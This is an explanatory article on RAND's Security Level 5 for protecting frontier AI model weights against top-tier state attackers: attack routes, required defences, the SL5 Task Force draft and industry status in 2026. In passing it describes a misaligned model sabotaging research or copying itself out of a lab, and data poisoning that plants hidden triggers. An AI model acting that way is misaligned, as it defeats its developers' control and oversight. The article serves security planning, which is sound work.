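# Security Level 5 for AI models: why it is considered out of reach today, and whether it can be reached later

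## What Security Level 5 means and which attackers it is meant to stop

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels of protection for the weights of an AI model. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's restrictions. The American research organisation RAND proposed the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Each level is meant to stop a different class of attacker: amateurs for SL1, and for SL5 the few operations that the world's most capable states give top priority. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

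### Why weights are worth stealing, and easier to guard than ideas

Training a frontier model takes money, data, computing power and a good deal of research, and the weights are the result. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of that and needs only the model's architecture (the plan of the network that the weights fill in) and computing power to run it. A capable thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and in 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). After that, nobody can monitor how the thief uses the model or take the copy back. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had permanently leaked by 2024, citing press reports about Meta and the French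 company Mistral.

The file containing a model's weights is easier to guard than most secrets of its value. It is terabytes in size, which gives a defender a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy it. Few people need to read it. Users and most researchers want the model's answers, which a company can provide through software that never hands over the weights, while keeping the file on a small number of closely watched machines. A model's architecture is harder to protect because many employees need to know it, and any of them can memorize it and take it elsewhere. Companies never had exclusive control of their training data, because they scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.

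Over a line that carries 10,000 bits per second, copying out one terabyte (eight trillion bits) takes about 25 years. A page of text that explains a new training method, about 3,000 characters, takes less than three seconds.

Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examined the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some could be explained in a casual conversation. They are no less valuable than weights. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers can apply a stolen training method to every later model, while stolen weights provide a working model immediately.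 The 2024 decision to focus on weights therefore rests partly on what a company can practically protect. A company may well choose different security levels for the two, and the 2026 report gives the example of Level 4 for weights and Level 2 for insights.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), a single scale that combines staff, time, money and existing access. Each security level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number.

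| Level | Wording of the promise | Attackers | Approximate size of one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" | OC2: professionals in search of easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
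| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" | OC4: standard operations of leading state institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | OC5: top-priority operations of the top state institutions | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure that took decades to develop |

RAND's formal definition of SL5 is weaker than its definitions of the lower levels. For the first four levels, it describes a system that will probably hold. For SL5, it requires only a plausible case that the system would hold against most such operations. The word "most" also appears in the definitions of SL2 and SL4. A company could meet the SL5 definition and still have its weights stolen, and it is hard to see what short of a series of thefts would prove that it had never met the definition. Elsewhere in the report, RAND uses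 firmer shorthand, describing an SL5 system as "protected from" these operations.

From OC4 to OC5, the staff grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. RAND also assumes that OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public, in human intelligence and physical operations as well as in hacking. A state backs them and can give them legal cover and intercept communications infrastructure on their behalf. Staff and budget on this scale would be modest for a great power, though large for a company. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and an OC5 team would equal well under one per cent of that number.

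The classes describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the same state can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but OC5 operations only a handful of times. A company at SL4 should therefore withstand most of a leading state's routine attempts. SL5 becomes relevant once that state makes the company's weights one of its top priorities. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that works in secret. Defending against a government that uses its intelligence services on companies on its own soil is much harder than the levels suggest.

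RAND attaches no probability to SL5. In an online forum, one commentator suggested that even an attack among the three that China ranked highest in a given year should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to get the weights within two years. This is one person's reading, but it makes the standard specific enough to debate precisely. It is stricter than RAND's definition, in which "most" could mean little more than half, and it adds a time limit that RAND leaves open.

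### How RAND decided which defences belong to which level

Each level describes an outcome, so RAND added a benchmark to each one that lists the measures it estimates a company would need at minimum. Each list includes all the measures from the lower levels. RAND offers these lists for calibration and says that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The lists rest mainly on RAND's interviews with 32 experts, according to its chapter on method (the number given in its conclusion is 31). Six came from national-security agencies and six from the security industry. Fourteen were senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such organisations, and two were specialists in the insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, sabotages or acts under coercion.

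With their help and a review of the literature, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct routes by which an attacker can get closer to the weights. RAND included a route only if there was evidence of its real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts described real cases that are not public. The attacker's goal on every route is exfiltration, which means copying protected data, here the weights, out of the place where the company keeps it.

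The 38 routes fall into nine categories. Four involve ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials such as passwords, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten second copy of the weights. Much of the first category depends on zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A fifth category is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on another model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities, without accessing the original weights.

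The first of the remaining categories, human intelligence, covers bribery, extortion and placing agents among job applicants. Supply-chain attacks go through the equipment, code and services that the target gets from others. Physical attacks range from planting a device to an armed break-in. The last category is unusual access to data or networks. Its best-known example is the side channel, in which information leaks through physical effects of computation, such as timing, power use or radio emissions.

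The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND set aside opinions that known cases contradicted. The table shows seven of the 38 routes, with the level that follows from the scores.

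| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences begin at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Reaching a network that has no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | SL3 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Placing an agent among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
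| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

The last column places each defence at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack route it is meant to block. Side channels score 1 for the first three attacker classes and 2 for OC4, so defences against them begin at SL4, with protection against the simplest attacks that use radio emissions, and become stricter at SL5.

These scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 security. If the attack consists of defeating a particular defence, they assume the company has that defence too. They also count any step that brings the attacker nearer to the weights as a success. A 5 for bribery therefore does not mean that a top state has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a well-guarded model by bribery. A score of 1 can understate the risk, because it applies to a single operation. If five independent attempts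 each have a 20 per cent chance of success, at least one succeeds about two times in three.

On the rule alone, SL5 would add only one new subject to SL4. In the full table of scores, nine routes score 1 for the three lower classes of attacker and more than 1 for a state (RAND's text counts eight), and only one of these, military takeover, first scores above 1 at OC5. OC5 stands out for how often it succeeds. It scores a 5 on 20 of the 38 routes, including all five forms of human intelligence, while OC4 scores a 5 on nine and OC3 on two. RAND moved from these scores to its SL5 benchmark through repeated consultation, mainly about how many layers of defence such an attacker calls for, and it acknowledges that the benchmarks do not follow directly from the scores.

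The content of SL5 depends on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3. They disagreed most about side channels and access to zero-days in bulk. RAND also warns that its estimates may be too low. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases will miss them.

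### A wider target under the same name

RAND's report covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of model weights. It leaves out models that a company has already published, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. Security specialists usually distinguish three aims: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping systems working when people need them). RAND's SL5 is about the confidentiality of a single asset, the weights.

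The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, uses the term more broadly than RAND does. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), keeps RAND's top attacker, with 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion, but covers more things to protect. These include the models that a company designates as dangerous or valuable enough to need protection, and the research and software that would help a rival build comparable ones. The draft also covers inputs, because an attacker can use training data to corrupt a model or plant a hidden trigger in it, and outputs, because they can be used for distillation, which RAND had already counted among its 38 attack routes. It aims to protect the integrity and availability of all of these as well as their confidentiality, so it addresses sabotage as well as theft. It also treats a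 misaligned model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures specific to that case.

The reason is that the draft is written for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Most of such a laboratory's value would come from its models' internal research, so a hostile state could gain by sabotaging that research as well as by stealing a model. The draft also describes an SL5 system slightly more boldly than RAND does, as one that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, leaving out RAND's qualifiers "be claimed to" and "most".

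This wider scope makes the target harder to reach, because the terabytes of data that make weights hard to steal don't protect a research idea or keep a few altered examples out of the training data. A laboratory could satisfy RAND's definition and still fall well short of the draft's, so people who disagree about whether SL5 is achievable may be using different definitions. RAND's later work has also widened its scope, though differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a separate five-level scale for research secrets to the one for weights, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers integrity as well as confidentiality.

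### Terms for the defences

An air gap means that a protected system has no network connection to the outside world. This makes an attack harder but not impossible, since someone can still carry an infected device across the gap. In the draft standard, the weight enclave is the innermost isolated zone and the only place where anyone may use protected weights. An output-rate limit is a physical cap on how much data can leave a system per second, set so low that copying the weights would take too long. Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the next. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

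An accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as a data-centre GPU. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but an accelerator ordinarily has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing, even from the machine's operator. It is usually combined with attestation, which is cryptographic proof from a chip of its identity and the code it is running. The owner of the weights can then withhold the decryption key until attestation confirms that the chip is genuine and running approved code.

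Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or circuit behaves as its specification requires. It covers every case within the specification, while testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. The proof doesn't cover anything outside the specification, so a verified circuit can still leak secrets through its power use.

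## The claim that SL5 cannot be met today, and whether it still holds

In 2024 RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It added that putting all the SL5 measures in place will probably take help from the national security community, meaning the government's intelligence and defence agencies. It also wrote that nobody could yet feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles".

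Each statement has a limited scope. "Currently" meant mid-2024. The remark about the national security community concerns who has to take part, and "probably" allows that a company might manage alone. The sentence about internet-connected systems applies only to a company that stays online, buys existing products and follows ordinary practice. It does not address what a company could achieve with a disconnected system or with equipment it designs itself.

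### Three ways to read "not possible"

People who repeat the claim that SL5 cannot be met today may mean that no product on sale is good enough, that no organisation has met it yet, or that nobody could meet it whatever they built. A company can develop a missing product or be the first to meet SL5. But if nobody could ever meet it, the sensible course might be to avoid creating models whose theft would be a disaster.

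RAND writes that reaching SL5 is "currently not possible", which implies that no organisation had reached it, and that existing products are not enough. It also knew of no example of the device on which its plan for production use depends. But RAND does not claim that SL5 is permanently out of reach. It writes that organisations still have to develop several of the measures, and that it left out any that would require novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. RAND therefore expected engineers to be able to build the measures it listed, though it warns that some of the work may take years. Some of the experts it interviewed believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, but RAND did not adopt their view.

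The SL5 benchmark is only an estimated minimum, so a company could carry out every measure in it and still lack a plausible case that it would stop most OC5 operations.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it attaches to more capable models, it cited RAND's "currently not possible" statement to explain why a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements by itself. RAND's remark about the national security community gives this reading some support, but RAND wrote only that outside help was likely to be necessary. The reading is also convenient for a company that would otherwise have to meet those requirements.

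### The SL5 benchmark, item by item

An SL5 system needs the measures below in addition to everything in the four lower benchmarks. The last column shows which of the measures below already exist. RAND does not mark this, so the column is based on the precedents RAND cites and on common practice in government and industry.

| Measure | What RAND asks for | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Completely isolated network | No more than 50 GB leaves per month by any route, and only after several people have approved it | Governments keep classified data on isolated networks. A company would have to build one large enough to train a frontier model |
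| Sealed hardware for models in production | A tamper-proof device that runs the model and cannot output the weights | Still to be built. Similar devices guard cryptographic keys |
| Side-channel measures | Noise, time delays and other tools on external connections | Governments shield rooms against radio leaks. Engineers would have to design the measures for AI systems |
| Formally verified hardware | Proof that the components critical to the weights' security work correctly | Chip makers use the method on parts of their designs. Some of the components that RAND wants verified do not exist yet |
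| Supervised access | Nobody, however senior, works with the system alone | Yes. Armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons |
| Unrecoverable keys | No back-up or reset for any key that protects the weights | Yes, as a policy that a company can adopt |
| Top Secret-grade protection | Protection equal to US rules for Top Secret intelligence material | Yes, in government. A company would need official help with the full specifications |
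| Constant inference time | Running the model takes equally long whatever the values of its weights | Routine in cryptographic software. Engineers would have to adapt it to large models |
| Restricted suppliers | Software and hardware made in-house or recommended by an extremely reliable source | Partly, in government purchasing. AI accelerators are a gap |
| Zero-day search | A dedicated team of top specialists looks for unknown flaws that could affect the system | Yes. Google's Project Zero does this for widely used software |
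| Eight independent layers | Each layer should hold even if all the others fail | Layered defence is common. RAND cites no example with eight layers |

A determined organisation could start doing roughly half of the list now, along with several measures left out of the table. These steps are expensive and inconvenient, but none of them requires an invention. RAND calls for several armed guards at all times, and frequent inspections of every device in the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. Workers must physically remove or disable cameras, microphones and wireless parts. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection and counterintelligence support, to make them harder to threaten. Nobody may connect an outside device to repair the system, however urgent the fault.

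Some security measures are technically simple but hard for companies to accept, such as making encryption keys unrecoverable. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems often give a few people, sometimes in legal or operations departments, emergency access to all the encryption keys. An attacker who deceives or coerces one of them gets past most of the other defences. Removing that access closes this route, but a company that then loses a key permanently loses the data. Many executives would hesitate to accept that risk for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

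The eight layers are harder to assess because RAND does not specify what they would be. It does define independence strictly: in a security review, testers examine each layer as if the attacker had already defeated all the others, and if one layer fails, the whole system is considered to have failed. The number of layers is high because the attacker may have many zero-days at once. RAND notes that monitoring software and a modest number of layers can work against an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with fifty.

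An attacker with an even chance against each layer would get through four layers once in 16 attempts, and through eight once in 256, but only if the layers are independent. Two layers that run on the same type of chip, or trust the same administrator, may fail together. A company that buys most of its equipment from a few suppliers will find it hard to build eight layers that share nothing important.

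Nearly all the items that nobody had built in 2024 concern models while they are running. RAND also warns that AI-specific defences, such as constant inference time, are newer and less reliable than most of the other measures.

### Why stored weights are easier to protect than weights in use

A company that only wants to keep a copy of its weights safe can disconnect the machine, lock the room and let almost nothing out. RAND asks for complete isolation everywhere except in production, where a model serves users. It expects companies to use the isolated network for training and for at least the research that needs direct access to the weights. Staff would work on the system in person. Data would leave rarely, encrypted and on easily destroyed media, perhaps optical discs, each holding at most a hundredth of the full weights.

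Under the monthly cap of 50 GB, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to copy out. But elsewhere RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief could make do with a compressed or partial copy a tenth of that size or smaller, which would take two months or less. The cap therefore gives good protection only if the people who approve each transfer understand what it contains.

Production removes most of these advantages. The system has to accept text from strangers at any hour and answer within seconds, so nobody can review each answer by hand. The company also needs copies of the weights on many machines. RAND has to accommodate this even in its strictest rules, which describe the SL5 network as completely isolated but permit external connections for production-critical uses.

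Its proposed solution is a new version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that holds a cryptographic key and uses it on request without releasing it. In the AI version, the model's weights would stay inside the module. Its hardware would allow it only to run or fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) on request and return the results. A company that trained its model in the isolated network would load the weights into the module there, and the module would be the only storage device that could carry them out.

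Fine-tuning makes this difficult. Engineers who fine-tune a model choose a loss function, a formula that scores the model's output and so determines how training changes the weights. RAND warns that an engineer who can run the model with any loss function they choose, and see the result, can extract the weights. The module would therefore have to restrict which loss functions engineers can use, and each restriction takes away some of the freedom that researchers want.

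As a precedent, RAND points to the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose signatures underpin secure connections on the web. These keys are extremely sensitive, yet services used by much of the world depend on them. The comparison is limited because a private key is small enough to fit in one device, while a frontier model takes up terabytes and runs on many accelerators that have to exchange data quickly.

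RAND lists several questions it could not answer in 2024. Should a company be able to copy weights to more modules when demand rises, and if so, how? How would accelerators keep their weights in step during training? How could the module stop information about the weights from leaking through ordinary answers, or through gradients, the signals that tell a training program how to adjust the weights? RAND says it avoided measures that need novel research, but preventing leaks through answers and gradients looks like a research problem at least as much as an engineering one. Pessimism about SL5 is therefore better founded for models in production than for models in storage.

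Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, which RAND leaves to separate defences.

### Where the leading companies stood at the end of 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were "at or just below" SL3. Reuters said in an account published in Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately replied to its questions.

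One named source supports the assessment. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves. She told the Financial Times that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that doing better would slow their model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do much more and that government should require it. RAND thanked Neuberger among other experts in its 2024 report, so she has some familiarity with how it measures security.

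Such ratings are approximate, and two assessors might rate the same company "just below SL3" and "at SL3". RAND calls it difficult and even controversial to decide which real systems meet which level, and its experts disagreed about whether the SL3 list should be slightly longer or shorter. Neither Gupta nor Daily Sabah says who the assessors were or which version of the list they used.

That uncertainty makes little difference for SL5, because the Financial Times' sources would have to be wrong by about two levels for either company to have reached it. To get from SL3 to SL4, a company would need a security team of about 100 people, including at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level hacking operations. It would also need hardware that caps the system's output, and four independent layers of defence instead of two. SL5 requires the measures in the SL5 table on top of these.

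Anthropic made a similar admission in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, an appendix explains that the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together new zero-days. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of protecting against those insiders and states.

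Anthropic's statement is strong evidence about its own security, because a company gains little from telling customers and spies that it could not stop a determined state attacker. It is weaker evidence about competitors, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and the claim makes its own position look normal.

Rud.is also lists the ten controls that Anthropic describes:

- limits on the bandwidth of outgoing data;
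- approval by two people for access to the weights;
- a rule that only approved programs may run;
- physical security keys for logging in;
- authorisation of each device;
- restrictions on where in the cloud the company stores data;
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts;
- division of the network into separate segments;
- central monitoring that looks for anomalies;
- refusal of privileged operations from unapproved network locations.

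Most of these ten controls correspond to RAND's measures for SL2 and SL3. RAND first lists security keys at SL2, and two-person approval and anomaly monitoring at SL3. The rule about approved programs belongs to SL4. The bandwidth limits might too, but RAND wants hardware to enforce them at that level. None of the ten is among the measures RAND adds at SL5, and none resembles the sealed module. The comparison fits the Financial Times' rating quite well, although Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the controls and the public cannot tell which six.

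Anthropic learned of an April 2026 intrusion through an outside tip, The Next Web reports. Contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic closed it on the day it found out. The contractors used the models but took no weights, so this was not a failure of the controls listed above. They were also far less capable than an OC5 team, which would work hard to keep anyone from being able to send a tip.

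Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. According to rud.is, the company gives three reasons: it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, attackers gain from better AI faster than defences mature, and theft becomes more attractive as companies close the legitimate ways of learning from their models. Tighter checks on customers and better defences against distillation could therefore lead to more attempts to steal the weights.

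It has also become less certain that current encryption is secure. In the same week as the Financial Times report, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, as Gupta reports. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", while a joint statement with other officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread, according to Daily Sabah. RAND's rules for moving data out of an isolated network rely on well-known encryption methods. Officials had not specified the discoveries, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether they extend to those methods. If they do, a part of the benchmark that looked ready in 2024 will need replacing.

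RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is another sign of how far the industry still had to go. It turns SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue, against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls to be introduced step by step within six to 12 months, so a company that began on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027. This timetable is RAND's estimate of what is feasible, and it covers only SL3.

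The draft SL5 standard does not show that anyone has reached SL5. Thiergart and colleagues present it as a first version and concentrate on facilities, hardware and workforce, which a company has to plan years ahead. This focus suggests that laboratories do not yet have these in place. The draft also still lacks measures specific to misaligned models.

As of December 2026, RAND's claim still holds for OpenAI and Anthropic in the sense that neither has reached SL5. The public evidence on other developers is thinner and consists largely of Anthropic's remark. Whether a company could reach SL5 depends partly on the order in which it does the work. RAND generally recommends that a company complete one level before investing in the next, but a company that has to move up several levels within a few years may need to start on the slowest parts of the higher levels while it is still finishing the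 lower ones.

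## The case that a directed effort could reach SL5 within a few years

The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, wants the leading American AI laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of choosing to. It plans to start the slowest work first. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit that houses the group, concedes on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a special effort SL5 will probably arrive too late, after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. The optimistic claim therefore depends on somebody organising the work and paying for it in time.

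Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, takes a similar view. In an essay for IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank), he proposes a national "sprint" led by the White House. This is consistent with RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible". Nevo still writes that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would be years away from managing it, and he sees that delay as the reason to begin.

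### Parts that exist, and parts that take years to get

Governments already do much of what SL5 requires. Intelligence agencies work in rooms that keep radio signals in, the NSA certifies encryption devices for classified traffic, and the US Defense Department has rules for cloud companies that hold secret data. But according to Nevo, no existing facility or security plan could allow full use of frontier AI systems while also defending them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The optimists think most of the remaining work is adaptation and engineering.

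Lisa Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-leader, advised in her conference talk *Security* reusing government methods, adapting them where possible and inventing new ones only where neither works. She also described where government methods do not fit. US security clearances take too long for the industry. Dividing information among small, separate groups, as most American insider-threat programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. Many of the laboratories' technical staff are not US citizens, and the companies may be unable to replace them. Few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. There is also no time to move the chip supply chain to the US.

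She proposes compensating controls, which are measures that make up for weaknesses nobody can fix in time. She also wants a much simpler training system, because each additional piece of software gives attackers another possible way in.

Thiergart thought the effort was about three years late but still possible "if we try really hard". She runs the project, and she put no number on its chances. She said the work would in any case make attacks on the laboratories a lot more expensive. The target may have slipped since. In May 2025 she gave it as three years, ideally less, which meant spring 2028 at the latest, while the March 2026 draft gives 2028/2029. Over the same ten months, the group grew from around 40 people to a technical track of 100, with a separate track for executives.

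The argument for starting now follows from the six-month promise. A laboratory that can switch to SL5 in six months must already have everything that takes longer than that to obtain, so Thiergart and colleagues begin with facilities, hardware and staff. Chip makers have to include security features before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory. A customer that asks later has to wait for another generation of chips. Builders have to plan radio shielding into a data centre's structure because they can't add it at short notice.

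If suitable chips arrive two years after a laboratory reaches an agreement with a chip maker, a laboratory that wants to be able to choose SL5 in January 2029 would need that agreement by January 2027. Its system would then be running by July 2029. The two years are an assumption, since the draft says only that such features take "years". If the chips took longer, the deadline would fall before January 2027.

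The Task Force has a reason to want this particular date. Its draft was written with automated AI research in mind and cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028.

The option is appealing because it lets a laboratory pay for the building and the chips in advance, but wait to accept the daily restrictions that slow its research until the threat justifies them. Nevo says that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, and that the country can decide later whether to require them, reward their use or leave the choice to companies.

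The plan's weakness is that an attacker can also start early. An OC5 operation may last for years, so a state could recruit an employee or tamper with a shipment of equipment long before the laboratory switches to SL5. Any staff and hardware the laboratory plans to rely on after the switch therefore need SL5-grade checks from the day they arrive, so some restrictions have to start before the decision to switch. The switch itself would also be risky, because it would be large and untested, and staff who have never worked on an isolated network would have only six months to learn.

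### The draft standard as a design

The outermost part of the design is the building. Thiergart and colleagues take their construction rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US standard for rooms in which agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also muffles sound. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power equipment stops outsiders from learning anything by monitoring the electricity supply. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. If sensitive material lies outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. The draft calls such an area a Red Zone.

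The SL5 Network is the computer network on which the laboratory develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. All its equipment is inside Red Zones, and it is air-gapped in the sense that it has no connection to any external network. It can still cover several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, because the laboratory may link them by encrypted lines, which may run long distances outside its walls. Data on each line passes through two encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one leaves the other still working, as in the NSA's "Rule of Two".

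The weight enclaves are inside the SL5 Network. Training, fine-tuning, answering queries and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) all require direct access to the weights, so they take place only in these enclaves. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. The racks that hold the machines have their own 100-decibel shielding, which reduces the power of an escaping radio signal by a factor of ten billion.

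Only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. The accelerators check the signatures themselves and block the host computer from reading their memory, so an attacker who takes over that computer still can't read the weights. No accelerator on the market meets all these requirements.

The output-rate limit on each enclave slows the theft of weights even if the other defences fail and nobody notices. It depends on weights being much larger than the outputs researchers need, and Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open.

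The draft uses five sensitivity levels for staff, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Two people must approve any critical operation that involves a protected model. Data from outside stays in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it for attacks on AI systems.

These measures cover most routes an attacker might take to the weights, and most have a precedent in government, though on a much smaller scale. A secure room for analysts holds people and some computers, while a frontier training site holds vast numbers of accelerators that need power, cooling and frequent repair. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that SL5 may need an updated version of Directive 705 with additions for AI data centres.

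### One experiment under these rules

Suppose a researcher finds a set of mathematics problems on a university website and wants to test whether a new way of fine-tuning on them improves the laboratory's best model. At an ordinary company, the researcher might download the problems, write some code and see the first results the same afternoon.

Under the draft, the problems go to the staging area first. Software checks them for poisoned examples (training data that someone has altered to corrupt a model) and for hidden instructions. If it flags anything, the file goes into quarantine, where people review everything or a sample. Only data that passes moves on to the internal network.

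Researchers work in a Red Zone, the only place with access to the SL5 Network. It has no wireless devices or video calls. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and only people at the fifth and highest sensitivity level may enter unescorted, so a fourth-level researcher needs a fifth-level colleague at hand all day. The draft describes the fifth level as one for custodians of the weights, but a laboratory with hundreds of researchers would have to vet many more people to that level than this description suggests, or employ many escorts.

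Writing the first version of the code is less of a problem. The researcher can try it on a less sensitive model outside the enclave. As their main concession to speed, Thiergart and colleagues allow code to run there without full human review, provided it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. They expect AI models to write and run many experiments this way.

The real test has to run in the enclave because it needs the protected model. The draft bans interactive coding there, so the researcher can't type a command, see what happens and correct it. The complete program must be tested and signed before it runs. If a small error makes it fail, the researcher has to fix it outside the enclave and submit the program again. Much research code fails at the first attempt, so this is probably where the rules would add the most time.

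A table of scores is small enough to leave the enclave easily. The model's full written reasoning on every problem might use up too much of the output allowance, so the draft suggests removing it, combining results or doing the analysis inside the enclave. If the scores look strange, the researcher may need another signed program to find out why.

Fine-tuning has also produced a new set of weights, which are too large to send over the capped connection. If a colleague at another site wants to use them, two people, including at least one weight custodian, have to authorise the transfer. Somebody then carries the encrypted weights to the other enclave on a physical device.

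How much these measures slow a laboratory depends on how often its work needs the protected weights. An engineer who builds testing tools would mainly notice the building and the lack of an internet connection, while a researcher who studies the model's internals would have to follow the signing rule every day.

This network has no publicly accessible parts, so the laboratory could not use it to offer the finished model to the public. In 2025 Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. The draft concentrates on internal research and so avoids the case RAND found hardest, a model in production. This makes the 2028/2029 date more believable, but only for a laboratory that can keep its best model internal.

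### Why the draft adapts a government catalogue

The specifications are an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay keeps the text of the existing controls and adds guidance or fills in values that the catalogue leaves to each organisation. For example, one control calls for a diverse set of technologies in components that the organisation chooses. The draft specifies encryptors between sites as the components and requires at least two suppliers for each connection.

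Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. High-security organisations have long used the catalogue, companies that already follow it can add the new requirements more easily, and readers can easily see what SL5 changes. RAND also adapted its SL3 controls from the catalogue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of gaps in existing standards, recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and noting where AI hardware needs something different. It also found that current data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against signal leakage, except in classified settings. The draft closes that gap with a separate chapter on facilities, which has no direct equivalent in the catalogue. NIST is developing its own AI overlays, in a project it now calls Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems,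 but does not require anyone to use them.

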